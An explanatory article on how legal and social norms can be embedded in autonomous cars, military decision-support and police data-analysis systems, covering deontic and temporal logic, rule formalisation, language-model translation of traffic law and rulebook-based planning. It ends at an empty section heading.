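# Embedding legal and social norms into autonomous driving, warfare and counter-terrorism data analysis systems

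## Norms, machines and three ways to make a machine comply

Embedding norms in a machine means designing it to follow the laws and customs of the place where it operates. The problem belongs to AI and law, a research field that has tried since the 1980s to put legal rules into a form computers can process. It also overlaps with machine ethics, the study of how machines could behave morally. For decades the question was largely theoretical, because computers seldom did the things that laws regulate. But now cars drive themselves, software proposes targets to armies, and police and intelligence services use programs that extract names and places from large sets of records.

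### What a norm is

A norm is a standard for what someone must, may or must not do, and that person is able to break it. Under Dutch traffic law, which Prakken uses as a case study in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, drivers must keep as far to the right as possible (an obligation) and must not block a crossing (a prohibition), while cyclists may ride in pairs (a permission).

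Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, dates from the 1950s (Markovich, Najjar and van der Torre, *New-Generation AIs Reasoning about Norms and Values*). Its standard version needs only one operator, O(p), which means "it is obligatory that p". A prohibition of p is then O(not p), and a permission of p is the absence of that prohibition, not-O(not p). The ban on blocking a crossing is therefore the same norm as a duty to leave the crossing clear. Lawmakers tend to use permissions more narrowly. Prakken points out that in the Dutch regulations an explicit permission usually marks an exception to a duty. The cyclists' permission, for example, releases one rider of each pair from the duty to keep as far right as possible.

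A legal norm is set by an authority such as a legislature, a court or a treaty. A social norm is unwritten and upheld by what people in a community expect of each other. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, distinguish the two by the penalties for breaking them. Legal norms are enforced with fines and imprisonment, while someone who breaks a social norm faces ostracism, ridicule or perhaps just a disapproving look. The two kinds of norm can conflict. For example, when a whole line of cars is moving a few miles an hour above the limit, the other drivers expect a driver to keep up, but the law forbids it.

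For a programmer, the more pressing difference is that legal norms are mostly written down, while social norms usually are not. Markovich and colleagues add that people are sometimes unaware of the social norms they follow. Someone therefore has to find out what the social norms are before a programmer can build them into a car.

Physical constraints remove the choice to disobey. A "no vehicles" sign at a park entrance expresses a norm that a driver can ignore, whereas a row of bollards serves the same purpose but leaves the driver no choice. Some theorists conclude that a restriction nobody can violate should not count as a norm, and Bench-Capon and Modgil liken such restrictions to the rules of a game, where the only alternative to compliance is not to play. The distinction matters in practice when engineers have to decide whether a machine should be able to violate a rule.

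### The systems in question

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It uses sensor readings to estimate where other road users are and where they are heading, and sets the car's course and speed accordingly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running in 15 US cities by late October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, the regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

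Military systems range from weapons that could select and attack a target on their own to decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options while a person formally decides. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US armed forces, is a decision-support system. It merges intelligence and other data streams for commanders and speeds up targeting. More than 100,000 people were using it in September 2026, twice as many as in January, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a report from a conference of defence officials. One of those officials credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day.

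Data analysis systems for police and intelligence services search records such as crime reports, travel bookings or communications data and flag people or places. The output may be a map of streets to patrol or a list of names with scores. An officer or analyst then decides whether to open a file, order a search or do nothing. Intelligence services keep much of this work secret, so its scale is harder to state than that of a driverless taxi fleet.

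### Why the norms have to go into the machine

In 2017, the British computer scientists Bench-Capon and Modgil wrote of an "increasing need for norms to be embedded in technology". They listed autonomous driving, warfare, and the analysis of big data for crime fighting and counter-terrorism. They described widespread deployment as coming ever closer, and it has since arrived on the roads and in targeting.

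Prakken gives the underlying reason most directly: once such systems are in use, "it is not the humans but the machines who act". Roughly, the argument is that the law regulates conduct, such as driving, by influencing the person who does it. A speed limit works because a driver knows about it, can slow down and wants to avoid a fine. When software drives, nobody in the car plays this role and a fine does not deter the software, so the limit affects the car's speed only if a designer makes the software follow it.

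Prakken accepts that some human or company is still responsible for what a machine does, but argues that this does not solve the design problem, because a person who is liable for a machine still needs it to behave in a way that keeps him or her within the law. This seems right, since liability gives somebody a motive to solve the problem but no instructions for doing so. Whether anyone other than a human can be bound by law is a separate dispute.

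The argument fits a driverless taxi better than it fits Maven or a police database, where an officer still gives the order and one could say that a human acts after all. The strength of that claim depends on what the officer actually does before approving and on which steps the software has already completed.

### How the task differs from older legal software

Programs have applied the law since at least the 1980s, when Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote one that derived the literal consequences of the British Nationality Act. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley described in 1990, took the facts of a dispute and generated arguments for both sides, with supporting precedents. A lawyer or official then read the output and decided. Bench-Capon and Modgil observe that such programs rarely made decisions themselves.

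A driverless car has to classify its own conduct, and in many cases no human will be able to check or override the result. That conduct is also in the future, usually the next few seconds. Older programs mostly dealt with past events, and even the forward-looking ones, for drafting contracts or assessing permit applications, dealt with classes of acts further in the future. Prakken thinks looking ahead makes the car's task easier in some ways, because the car does not have to establish what happened in the past, as courts struggle to do, although it does have to interpret its sensor data. The car also has no opponent arguing the other side.

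Most situations an autonomous car faces are also routine. It has to get from A to B within the traffic rules, not determine who was to blame for a collision. Unlike a tax program, however, it has a purpose other than applying the law, and the two can compete. Prakken therefore describes such machines as rule-guided rather than rule-governed. The law influences their behaviour alongside custom, common sense and the purpose of the trip, and sometimes one of these other influences prevails.

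Prakken also expects less need for explanation with autonomous cars. A legal argument is worth little without its reasons, whereas a car only has to behave lawfully, and if something goes wrong a log file may be enough for the court. That part of the contrast does not apply well to counter-terrorism or warfare. Someone whom a program has flagged as a suspect has good reason to ask why, and an officer deciding whether to approve a strike needs grounds for approval. The remark about routine cases also applies poorly to warfare, since a targeting error in an unusual case can kill people.

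### Regimentation

Prakken distinguishes three approaches to making a machine comply. Regimentation means designing the system so that it cannot perform forbidden actions. Engineers have always treated ordinary machines this way, and the bollards are a physical example.

In model checking, engineers describe the system and its surroundings as a set of possible states with transitions between them, and a program searches for any path that leads to a forbidden state. If it finds none, this proves that the software version is safe in every situation the description covers, which is a stronger guarantee than any other approach offers. The checking is done before the machine is switched on, and the machine itself neither contains nor uses a representation of the law.

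The guarantee is only as good as the description, as an example from California shows. For safety, Google had capped the speed of its experimental cars at 25 miles an hour in 35-mile-an-hour zones, so they could not break the speed limit there. Police stopped one of these cars when it was driving at 24 with a long queue behind it, because Californian law also prohibits driving so slowly as to impede normal traffic. The designers had prevented the car from breaching one norm in a way that made it breach another.

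Better designers could have avoided that problem, since the rule about slow driving already existed. Situations that nobody has described are harder to deal with. Researchers call a system closed if its designers can list everything that may happen in it, and open if they cannot. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate the difference with the park. One can prove that no vehicle will get past the bollards, but if somebody has a heart attack in the middle of the park, an ambulance cannot get past them either. The bollards then endanger one of the people they were meant to protect. The proof is still valid, but it applies to a model that did not include heart attacks.

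Designers can also leave harmful actions available to the machine, because they can only remove the ones they have thought of.

Defenders of regimentation could extend the model to handle each exception, for example by adding ambulances and making the bollards retractable, and each repair would work, but there will always be more exceptions. Researchers learned this in the 1980s from the rule that birds fly, which fails for penguins, birds with a broken wing and birds whose feet are set in concrete. Prakken draws the same conclusion for vehicles, arguing that checking a system in advance becomes impossible or of limited value once its inputs and behaviour are no longer fully predictable.

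Roads are a favourable case for regimentation. Prakken calls traffic fairly simple, closed and predictable compared with other areas of law, and its rules are correspondingly precise. War is a much worse case, because the enemy has a strong incentive to create situations that the designers did not foresee. The argument rules out relying on regimentation alone. A few hard limits added to another method may still be worth having, provided the designers have considered cases like the ambulance.

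### Reasoning and training

In the reasoning approach, the system uses an explicit model of the norms to work out, while running, what is lawful. For example, the model in a car on a Dutch motorway contains the duty to keep right, a provision that lifts this duty in traffic jams, and the duty to follow a police officer's instructions. In a jam, the car infers that it may choose the faster lane, but if an officer waves it to the right, it infers that it must go there. The main attraction is that a modest number of rules covers a very large number of situations, including combinations like this one that nobody needs to have tested. It helps that traffic law is compact and changes slowly compared with tax or social security law.

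The inference starts, though, from "there is a traffic jam" and "this person is a police officer", and the rules do not include a way to establish either from camera images. The system also gets stuck when the rules' terms are vague or when a situation calls for an exception that no one has written in. Bench-Capon and Modgil hope to handle such exceptions by also giving machines a model of the purposes behind the norms, an approach they call value-based reasoning.

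In the training approach, the system learns to follow norms from examples instead of explicit rules. Google said in March 2016 that it taught its car this way, giving it basic abilities to detect road users and unfamiliar objects and then a great deal of practice, rather than teaching it very specific things. Training is attractive for social norms because it can pick up what nobody has managed to write down. Markovich and colleagues describe several techniques for extracting unstated norms and values from records of what people do.

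Training a system does not guarantee that it will comply with norms. Engineers can only test it on many situations and count the failures, and its inner workings are mostly opaque to them. Frequent behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the law. A car trained on human driving, for example, would presumably learn to speed as people do when they think nobody is measuring. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that the authority of a norm extracted from data rests only on the number of cases supporting it, so these methods are good at finding rules but poor at finding exceptions. In a legal system, by contrast, a single judgment from the right court can create an exception that binds everyone.

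### Leaving the decision to a person

Designers can also have the software advise and leave the decision to a person, as the older legal programs did. Maven works this way, at least formally, and so does a system that gives a police analyst a list of names. The main advantage is that a person can recognise exceptions the designers did not foresee. For example, an attendant with a key can let an ambulance through the bollards.

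A remote adviser cannot confirm every swerve of a driverless taxi, so human approval is not available in the moments that matter most. In targeting, a person can approve each strike, but "a person decides" can describe anything from an hour of scrutiny to a click, so the time given to each decision matters. A rate of 340 strikes a day does not prove that the checks were superficial, because many people can share the work.

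Norms also apply to systems that only give advice. If a program recommends a target that the law protects, the officer has to catch the error. In data analysis, human review may come too late, because the law may restrict the search of people's records itself, and that search is finished before the analyst receives a name.

Prakken argues that regimentation and training do not spare engineers the work of formalising the law. Engineers who test cars against predetermined scenarios rely on some picture of traffic law to choose them, and nobody can tell whether that picture is complete while it stays implicit. Writing it down in ordinary language is not enough, because engineers usually cannot match a manoeuvre to a single article. Whether a lane change is lawful, for example, depends on how several provisions rank against each other. Someone therefore has to reason from the rules to find the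 correct behaviour, even at the design stage, and Prakken concludes that doing this reliably requires a formal version of them.

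## Writing traffic rules in a form a computer can check

A traffic rule can be written as a formula that a program checks against a car's movements. The formula is true if the car kept the rule and false if it broke it. Researchers mostly write these formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Ordinary logic is enough to state that a light is red, but many driving duties extend over time, such as waiting until the light changes.

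Automated driving systems already follow many traffic rules without containing such formulas. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rules are typically implicit in scattered pieces of the software, and that developers should instead state them explicitly in one place.

### From a legal sentence to a formula

In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues set out a procedure for turning traffic rules into formulas in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* and applied it to German motorways. They first collect the law on a situation, including court decisions, and restate it in precise everyday language so that lawyers can still check it. They then define each term as something a car can measure and combine the terms into a formula.

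In the United States, for example, drivers must stop for a school bus that is standing with its red lights flashing, and may not pass until the lights go off. Waymo's robotaxis have sometimes broken this rule. The version given here is simplified, because states differ on details such as whether drivers on the far side of a divided road must also stop.

The actors are the car and the school bus. The rule can be restated precisely as a requirement that whenever the bus is standing ahead with its red lights flashing, the car must stay behind a stopping point short of the bus until the lights go off.

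Each of these conditions becomes a predicate, a statement that is true or false at any given moment:

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| bus ahead | a school bus is on the car's road, in front of the car, with a speed within 0.01 metres per second of zero |
| red flashing | the bus's red lights are flashing |
| short of point | the distance from the car's front bumper to the stopping point is greater than zero |

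The speed tolerance is needed because sensors rarely measure exactly zero, and its value is the one Maierhofer and colleagues use for a stationary vehicle. The stopping point is a set distance behind the bus. Whoever writes the rule must take that distance from the state's law or choose it.

The formula is then:

always ((bus ahead and red flashing) → (short of point until not red flashing))

"Always" means that the part in brackets is true at every moment of the drive. The arrow means "if ... then", which is false only when the first half is true and the second half is false. The car therefore satisfies the rule automatically whenever there is no school bus. "A until B" means that B becomes true at some moment and A is true at every moment before it.

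Writing the rule this way reveals questions that are easy to miss in the English sentence. The standard definition of "until" requires the lights to go off eventually, so if a recording ends while they are still flashing, the car has broken the rule even if it waited perfectly. Engineers can avoid this with a weaker "until" that also accepts A holding to the end of the recording. The formula also lets a car creep towards the bus without stopping, as long as it stays short of the point. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the car to come to a standstill eventually unless the lights go off first.

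Some rules also need time limits. Maierhofer and colleagues use metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to words like "always" and "eventually". For example, if another vehicle cuts in and leaves the car too close behind it, their rule gives the car three seconds to restore a safe following distance.

### Measuring how far a rule is kept or broken

A true-or-false check gives the same result for a car that stops slightly too late and one that drives past the bus at full speed. Signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous measurements, can instead give a number called robustness, which measures by how much the car kept the rule (a positive number) or broke it (a negative one). Manas, Keser and Knoll note in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) that this helps with laws about things like a "sufficient" distance, where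 the margin matters.

For the predicate "short of point", the robustness at any moment is the distance left to the point. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, since a single violation is enough to break the rule. "Until" takes the lowest value over the moments before the lights go off. The flashing lights are either on or off, so they determine which moments are included but do not otherwise affect the robustness.

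Suppose a car's distances to the stopping point are 12, 5, 1.5 and -0.8 metres at four successive readings, and the lights flash throughout. The robustness is

min(12, 5, 1.5, -0.8) = -0.8

so the car broke the rule by 0.8 metres. An average would have been misleading here: it is about 4.4 metres, which looks like comfortable compliance. If the lights had gone off just before the fourth reading, only the first three distances would count, and the car would have kept the rule with 1.5 metres to spare.

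Robustness also shows how much measurement error it would take to change a verdict. The finding of a breach by 0.8 metres holds as long as every measured distance is off by less than 0.8 metres. Rules that combine distances with speeds are harder to score, because someone has to decide how many metres are equivalent to one metre per second.

### Testing the formulas on recorded driving

Checking the formulas against recordings of real traffic can reveal bad drafting. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles for several seconds each, most of them from drone recordings of German motorways. Only about 37% of the vehicles obeyed all the rules tested. About 63% kept a safe distance and 78% kept to the speed limit, while more than 99% avoided impeding traffic and overtaking illegally on the right.

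A low figure could mean that drivers break the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. Speeding and tailgating are common, so the first explanation is plausible, but the results depend on thresholds the researchers had to choose. In their formulas, a vehicle is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. A car may pass slow traffic on its left only at "slightly higher speed", which they define as less than 20 km/h faster. A car impedes traffic if it drives at least 54 km/h slower than it properly could, which helps explain why hardly any cars were found to impede traffic.

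Such numbers do not transfer easily to other roads. Californian police stopped the Google car for driving too slowly, but it was only about 18 km/h below the limit and would have passed the German motorway test.

Perfect scores must also be interpreted carefully. No vehicle in the sample reversed, made a U-turn or failed to leave a lane free for emergency vehicles in a jam, but the recordings contained no situations of these kinds. The scores show that the formulas raised no false alarms, but testing whether they would catch a real violation requires recordings or simulations of violations.

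### Which traffic codes researchers have formalised

Researchers expressed traffic rules in logic as early as 1991, to help lawyers and to teach the rules. Interest grew again with automated driving. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They wrote the rules in abstract form, proved that their measurable definitions matched the abstract rules, and then generated monitoring code.

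Much of this early work started from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries use as the basis for their national traffic law. Maierhofer and colleagues found it less concrete than national rules, so they combined it with the German road traffic regulations and court decisions. They later extended their work to intersections.

A larger German project involved a car manufacturer and a law firm. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe it in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). They identified over 160 rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them, but only 62% of those completely. The rest depended on terms that the team could define only partly or not at all. These were fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms the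 rules needed.

*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) formalises the British Highway Code's rules on junctions in Logical English. This is a restricted form of English that software converts into Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and if-then rules. One rule allows a vehicle to enter a junction if it has a green light and does not have to give way to another vehicle. The aim is for human drivers and automated vehicles to use the same text. This is harder because the Highway Code mixes statutory duties, marked "MUST", with advice on what a good driver should do.

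### Testing, monitoring and planning

Developers can use these formulas to test a system before release, to monitor it while it drives, or to restrict what its planner may choose.

Rules are easiest to check in testing before release, because the whole drive has already been recorded. The program can look up when the bus's lights went off and take as long as it needs. Westhofen and colleagues tested 26 of their rules on simulated traffic, using some scenarios in which a car kept the rule and others in which it broke it. Including both addresses the gap in the motorway recordings.

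For *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) installed a monitor in test vehicles at a Chinese competition for automated driving systems. As the vehicles drove on real roads among virtual traffic, the monitor compared their movements with requirements derived from Chinese law. More than half of the 20 systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on marked crossings, and about 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, but the organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the percentages don't indicate how the systems behave in ordinary driving.

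To prevent a breach rather than just record it, a monitoring program must forecast how nearby vehicles will move. Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026), in *MakSafe*, give the example of a car that is approaching a fork and must stay at least two seconds from a collision. The car and the vehicle in the left lane are both travelling at 5 metres per second. In the right lane, a vehicle 5.5 metres ahead is travelling at only 2 metres per second, so the car would close the gap in about 1.8 seconds. The program therefore accepts the left lane and rejects the right one. Each check takes well under a millisecond, but the result holds only if the other vehicles move as forecast, with constant acceleration.

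The planner is the part of the system that chooses the car's next movements. Manas and colleagues survey several ways a rule can restrict it. In a no-passing zone, the software can remove overtaking from the list of available manoeuvres. It can also require the planned path to satisfy an inequality, such as a minimum distance, or add a penalty for violations, so that the planner breaks a rule only when the alternatives are worse. Penalties require ranking the rules. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which keeping clear of pedestrians takes precedence over staying in lane.

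### Language models as translators of law

Formalising a traffic code by hand takes experts a long time, and they have to repeat part of the work whenever the law changes. Several groups have therefore tried using large language models for the translation.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tested this on 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to turn each rule into Prolog using three different prompts. The first gave the rule in ordinary language, with 19 worked examples. The second was the same but gave the rule in simplified English. The third had no examples but told the model to work in stages: list who does what under which conditions, describe the scene including facts the rule leaves unstated, and only then write the logic.

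Human graders counted a translation as correct only if the program ran and was faithful to the rule. The staged prompt got 15 of the 20 rules right, compared with 12 for ordinary language and 11 for simplified English. With so few rules, a difference of three could be due to chance.

With the ordinary-language prompt, the model mistranslated a lane for traffic going "straight ahead or turning left" as a lane for traffic doing both at once. All three methods failed on a rule that bans starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because they lost the link between the narrow lane and the ban. They also tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a ban with no end, because Prolog has no built-in way to express time. The same mistake in the school bus rule could leave a car waiting after the lights had gone off.

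Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they will not resolve vague terms in the law. GPT-4.1 often produced terms like "safe distance" without specifying the distance in metres. The law does not contain that number, so somebody has to supply it.

TR2MTL, a system from 2024, uses a language model to translate traffic rules directly into draft formulas in metric temporal logic, which a person then reviews. Zin and colleagues cite strong accuracy for it on a curated set of traffic rules.

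Jian and colleagues have the model write driving requirements in words instead of formal logic, such as a ban on parking in a work zone. The main difficulty is finding the provisions that apply to a given scene. They split five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the road features it concerns, choosing from 227 labels. Without special training, the small open model Qwen3-8B found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it chose were correct. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model often added labels for intersections and pedestrian crossings, which tend to occur with traffic lights but were not in the text. After the researchers trained a short set of extra inputs for each label, 76% of the model's choices were correct and it still found 95% of the correct labels.

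They then tested the requirements themselves on 896 combinations of road features, taken from 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by how many words each shared with an answer written by people. The model scored 0.73 for things a driver must do and 0.77 for things a driver must not do, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternative methods. The improvement is large, but shared wording is a weak test of legal accuracy, because "give way to vehicles from the left" and "give way to vehicles from the right" have nearly all their words in common but state different rules.

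### Checking a learned planner

Formulas can also provide some of the guarantee that the training approach lacks. A learned planner proposes an action, and a formal check determines whether the car may carry it out. Sartor and Wyner propose this arrangement for the Highway Code in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) report the most detailed test in *SANDRA*, using SanDRA, a system they built around a language model.

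SanDRA describes the traffic scene to the model in words and asks for up to three actions, ranked from best to worst. Each action combines a speed choice with a lane choice, such as slowing down and staying in lane. SanDRA turns the action into a temporal logic formula and joins it to formalised German traffic rules. It then calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach at each moment while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding the places where other vehicles may be. If there are no such positions and speeds at some moment, the car cannot carry out the action lawfully and safely, and SanDRA tries the next one. If all the actions fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan, usually braking.

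In one example, the car was approaching an intersection in a simulated German town, and the user had told it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first proposal was to accelerate into the right lane, and its second was to move there at constant speed. Both would have led to a collision. Its third proposal, to slow down and stay in lane, was safe but unlawful, because the car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule prohibits. SanDRA therefore brought the car to a standstill.

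Lin and colleagues also compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, in simulated motorway traffic. They used three combinations of lane number and traffic density, with 30 runs of each. The ranges below cover all three, for the versions of SanDRA that allow for every movement other vehicles might plausibly make:

| | DiLu | SanDRA, collision check only | SanDRA, collision and rule check |
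|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 53–93% | 100% | 100% |
| Average steps, out of 30, with no collision or rule breach | 8–12 | 13–17 | 20–21 |
| Average distance in completed runs | 95–117 m | 86–114 m | 70–86 m |
| Steps spent on fail-safe braking | none available | 4–8% | 26–27% |

The check eliminated collisions, and adding the traffic rules made the driving more lawful, but the car braked hard in about a quarter of the steps and covered less ground. This was partly because the simulation often started the car too close to the vehicle in front. Even with the rule check, the car broke at least one rule in roughly a third of the steps. Braking hard to restore a safe distance can violate the rule against unnecessary braking, so designers of such a system have to decide what it should do when rules conflict.

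Telling the language model about the traffic rules in its instructions made little difference to the safety of its proposals, which supports checking the rules separately. The check takes 0.03 seconds on average. Most of the delay came from GPT-4o, and each decision took more than five seconds in total. A small model running locally reduced the total to 0.67 seconds.

The guarantee still depends on predicting how other road users will move. When SanDRA accounted for only the most likely path of each vehicle, one of the 30 runs in the densest traffic ended in a collision despite the rule check. Allowing for every plausible movement avoids this if the assumptions about what other vehicles can do are correct.

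### What a correct formula leaves open

A program can prove that a planned path satisfies a formula, but not that the formula means the same thing as the law. Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem. For example, an engineer might train a car's recognition software only on road vehicles, while the lawyer who explained the rule meant "vehicle" to include trains. The software could still pass every later test, because the engineer would use the same narrow definition there. In the school bus example, an engineer who overlooks the duty of oncoming drivers would write a formula that allows them to drive past.

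Asking lawyers to review the everyday restatement of each rule reduces this risk, but some terms have no complete definition. Westhofen and colleagues handled such terms by writing two versions of each rule, one that is true only if the car certainly complied and one that is true only if it certainly committed a violation. Cases that satisfy neither stay undecided. This is more accurate than forcing a verdict, and it is useful for testing, where a person can look at the undecided cases later, but a moving car has to act before anyone can review them.

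Both Highway Code projects also assume that the sensor readings are correct. If the camera misses the school bus's flashing lights, the "if" part of the school bus rule evaluates to false, so the car satisfies the formula however fast it passes the bus. A monitor that relies on the same camera would also miss the violation.

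## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

Most traffic rules are defeasible, meaning they hold unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides them. Dutch drivers must keep right, but they may move left in a motorway jam or when a police officer tells them to. The school bus formula has no exceptions, so a car must stay behind the stopping point while the bus's lights are flashing, even if an officer is waving it past. Engineers therefore have to write each exception into the formula or rank the formula against others.

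An exception cancels a duty, so the driver in the jam breaches no duty. In a conflict, two duties apply and the driver cannot fulfil both. For example, Dutch drivers must not block a junction, but they must also stop where an officer tells them to, which may be in the middle of one.

Other duties arise only after somebody has broken a rule, such as a driver's duty to leave contact details after hitting a parked car. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. It is not an exception, because the driver still should not have hit the car. If an engineer encoded it as an exception, the model would treat hitting parked cars as lawful as long as the driver left contact details. Standard deontic logic represents such duties poorly because it treats as obligatory whatever is true in all ideal situations, and in an ideal situation nobody has hit the parked car.

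### How lawyers settle conflicts

Lawyers traditionally use three principles to resolve conflicts between rules. The more specific rule prevails over the more general one (*lex specialis*), the higher-ranking over the lower (*lex superior*), and the later over the earlier (*lex posterior*).

Dutch drivers must give way to traffic from the right, but a driver on an unpaved road must give way to drivers on a paved one, and this more specific rule takes precedence. The Dutch Road Traffic Act bans causing danger or impeding traffic. As a statute, it outranks the detailed traffic regulations, so a driver may not insist on a right of way if doing so would cause a crash. Later rules take precedence over earlier ones on the assumption that the legislature has changed its mind.

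Prakken finds that specificity and rank generally settle the conflicts in Dutch traffic law, with help from the regulations' own priority rules. Signs prevail over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and the instructions of officials over both signs and rules. If speed limits conflict, the lowest one applies.

The tie-breakers can also conflict with each other, as when a new general rule contradicts an old specific one. Sometimes none of them resolves the conflict. Dutch drivers who reverse, change lanes or make other special manoeuvres must give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the ordinary priority rules. The statutes did not settle which rule prevails, and in 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the rule on special manoeuvres does. A program could not have derived this from the legislation, so somebody has to add the court's decision to the model.

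### The Dutch keep-right rule

Prakken shows how a formal model can handle exceptions, using three articles of the Dutch regulations. Slightly simplified, they are:

- **Article 3:** if a car is on a public road, it must keep to the rightmost lane.
- **Article 13:** if a car is in a traffic jam on a motorway, it need not keep to the rightmost lane.
- **Article 82:** if an authorised official signals a driver to do something, the driver must do it.

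Article 13 has priority over Article 3 because it is more specific. A separate article on officials' instructions gives Article 82 priority over both.

On an open road without an officer, only Article 3 applies and the car keeps right. In a jam, Article 13 overrides Article 3, so the car may choose its lane. Article 82 requires the car to follow an officer's signal. It overrides Article 13 if an officer in a jam waves the car to the right, and Article 3 if an officer on an open road waves it to the left.

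This version stays close to the legal text but is awkward for designers. Suppose they want the car to take the fastest lane in a jam and need to show that this is lawful. Article 13 alone does not establish this, because an officer's instruction could defeat the article, and nothing in its wording indicates that.

Prakken therefore proposes compiling the rules, which means having a program translate the priorities into explicit exception clauses:

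- **Article 3:** if a car is on a public road and no exception to Article 3 applies, it must keep to the rightmost lane.
- **Exceptions to Article 3:** the car is in a motorway jam, or an official signals it to leave the rightmost lane.
- **Article 13:** if a car is in a motorway jam and no exception to Article 13 applies, it need not keep to the rightmost lane.
- **Exception to Article 13:** an official signals the car to keep to the rightmost lane.

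The program also treats each list of exceptions as complete, so a rule applies if none of its listed conditions is true. The designers can link the fastest-lane policy to Article 13 and its exceptions and test those conditions. The compiled form is most useful in regimentation and training, where only the designers consult the model. A car that reasons about the law while driving could use the priorities directly. When the law changes, programmers edit the original version and recompile it.

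The last exception above differs from the one Prakken printed, in which the official signals the car *not* to keep to the rightmost lane. The printed version seems to be a slip, because only an order to stay in the lane conflicts with being free to leave it. Under that version, a car waved to the right in a jam would be both obliged and not obliged to keep right. An expert can make this mistake with just three rules, which is a good reason to have a program do the compiling.

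### Rulebooks

Listing exceptions becomes impractical when many rules can conflict in many combinations. A rulebook instead ranks the rules, and the car uses the ranking to resolve conflicts as they come up. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced this method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used it in the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy.

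Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns a violation score to every possible course of events. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No option is excluded in advance, because sometimes every option violates some rule and the car still has to choose one.

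Any two rules can be ranked one above the other, ranked equally, or left unranked relative to each other. One option is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. Choosing the best option by this test is called minimum-violation planning.

If the rules form a total order, with each one ranked above or below every other, the planner compares the options on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. This is called a lexicographic order. A partial order leaves some pairs of rules unranked, so some options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

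Suppose a car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it. The car can stay where it is, edge forward past the stop line, or pull partly onto the pavement. All three are free of collisions, so a rule against collisions at the top of the rulebook would not separate them. The other scores, invented for this example, are:

| Manoeuvre | Ambulance delay (seconds) | Distance past the stop line (metres) | Distance onto the pavement (metres) |
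|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge forward | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pull onto the pavement | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The choice depends entirely on the ranking:

| Ranking, highest first | Choice |
|---|---|
| Ambulance, red light, pavement | Edge forward |
| Red light, ambulance, pavement | Pull onto the pavement |
| Red light, pavement, ambulance | Stay |

Under the second ranking, for instance, edging forward is ruled out first because it is the only manoeuvre that crosses the line. Pulling onto the pavement is then chosen over the remaining manoeuvre because it delays the ambulance by 6 seconds instead of 20.

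If the red-light rule ranks highest but the law does not rank making way for the ambulance against staying off the pavement, edging forward is still the worst option, but staying put and pulling onto the pavement are incomparable. The manufacturer may choose either, or a regulator can add the missing priority later. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority between unranked rules never reverses an existing preference in the rulebook. A company can therefore start from a rulebook shared by many countries and refine it for each one.

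A ranking that reduces the company's liability can also lead to a harder crash. In one test, the planner was made to detect two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one of them driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

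The company's rulebooks had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that it would take about 200 rules, in a dozen priority groups, to cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### A faster planner for ranked rules

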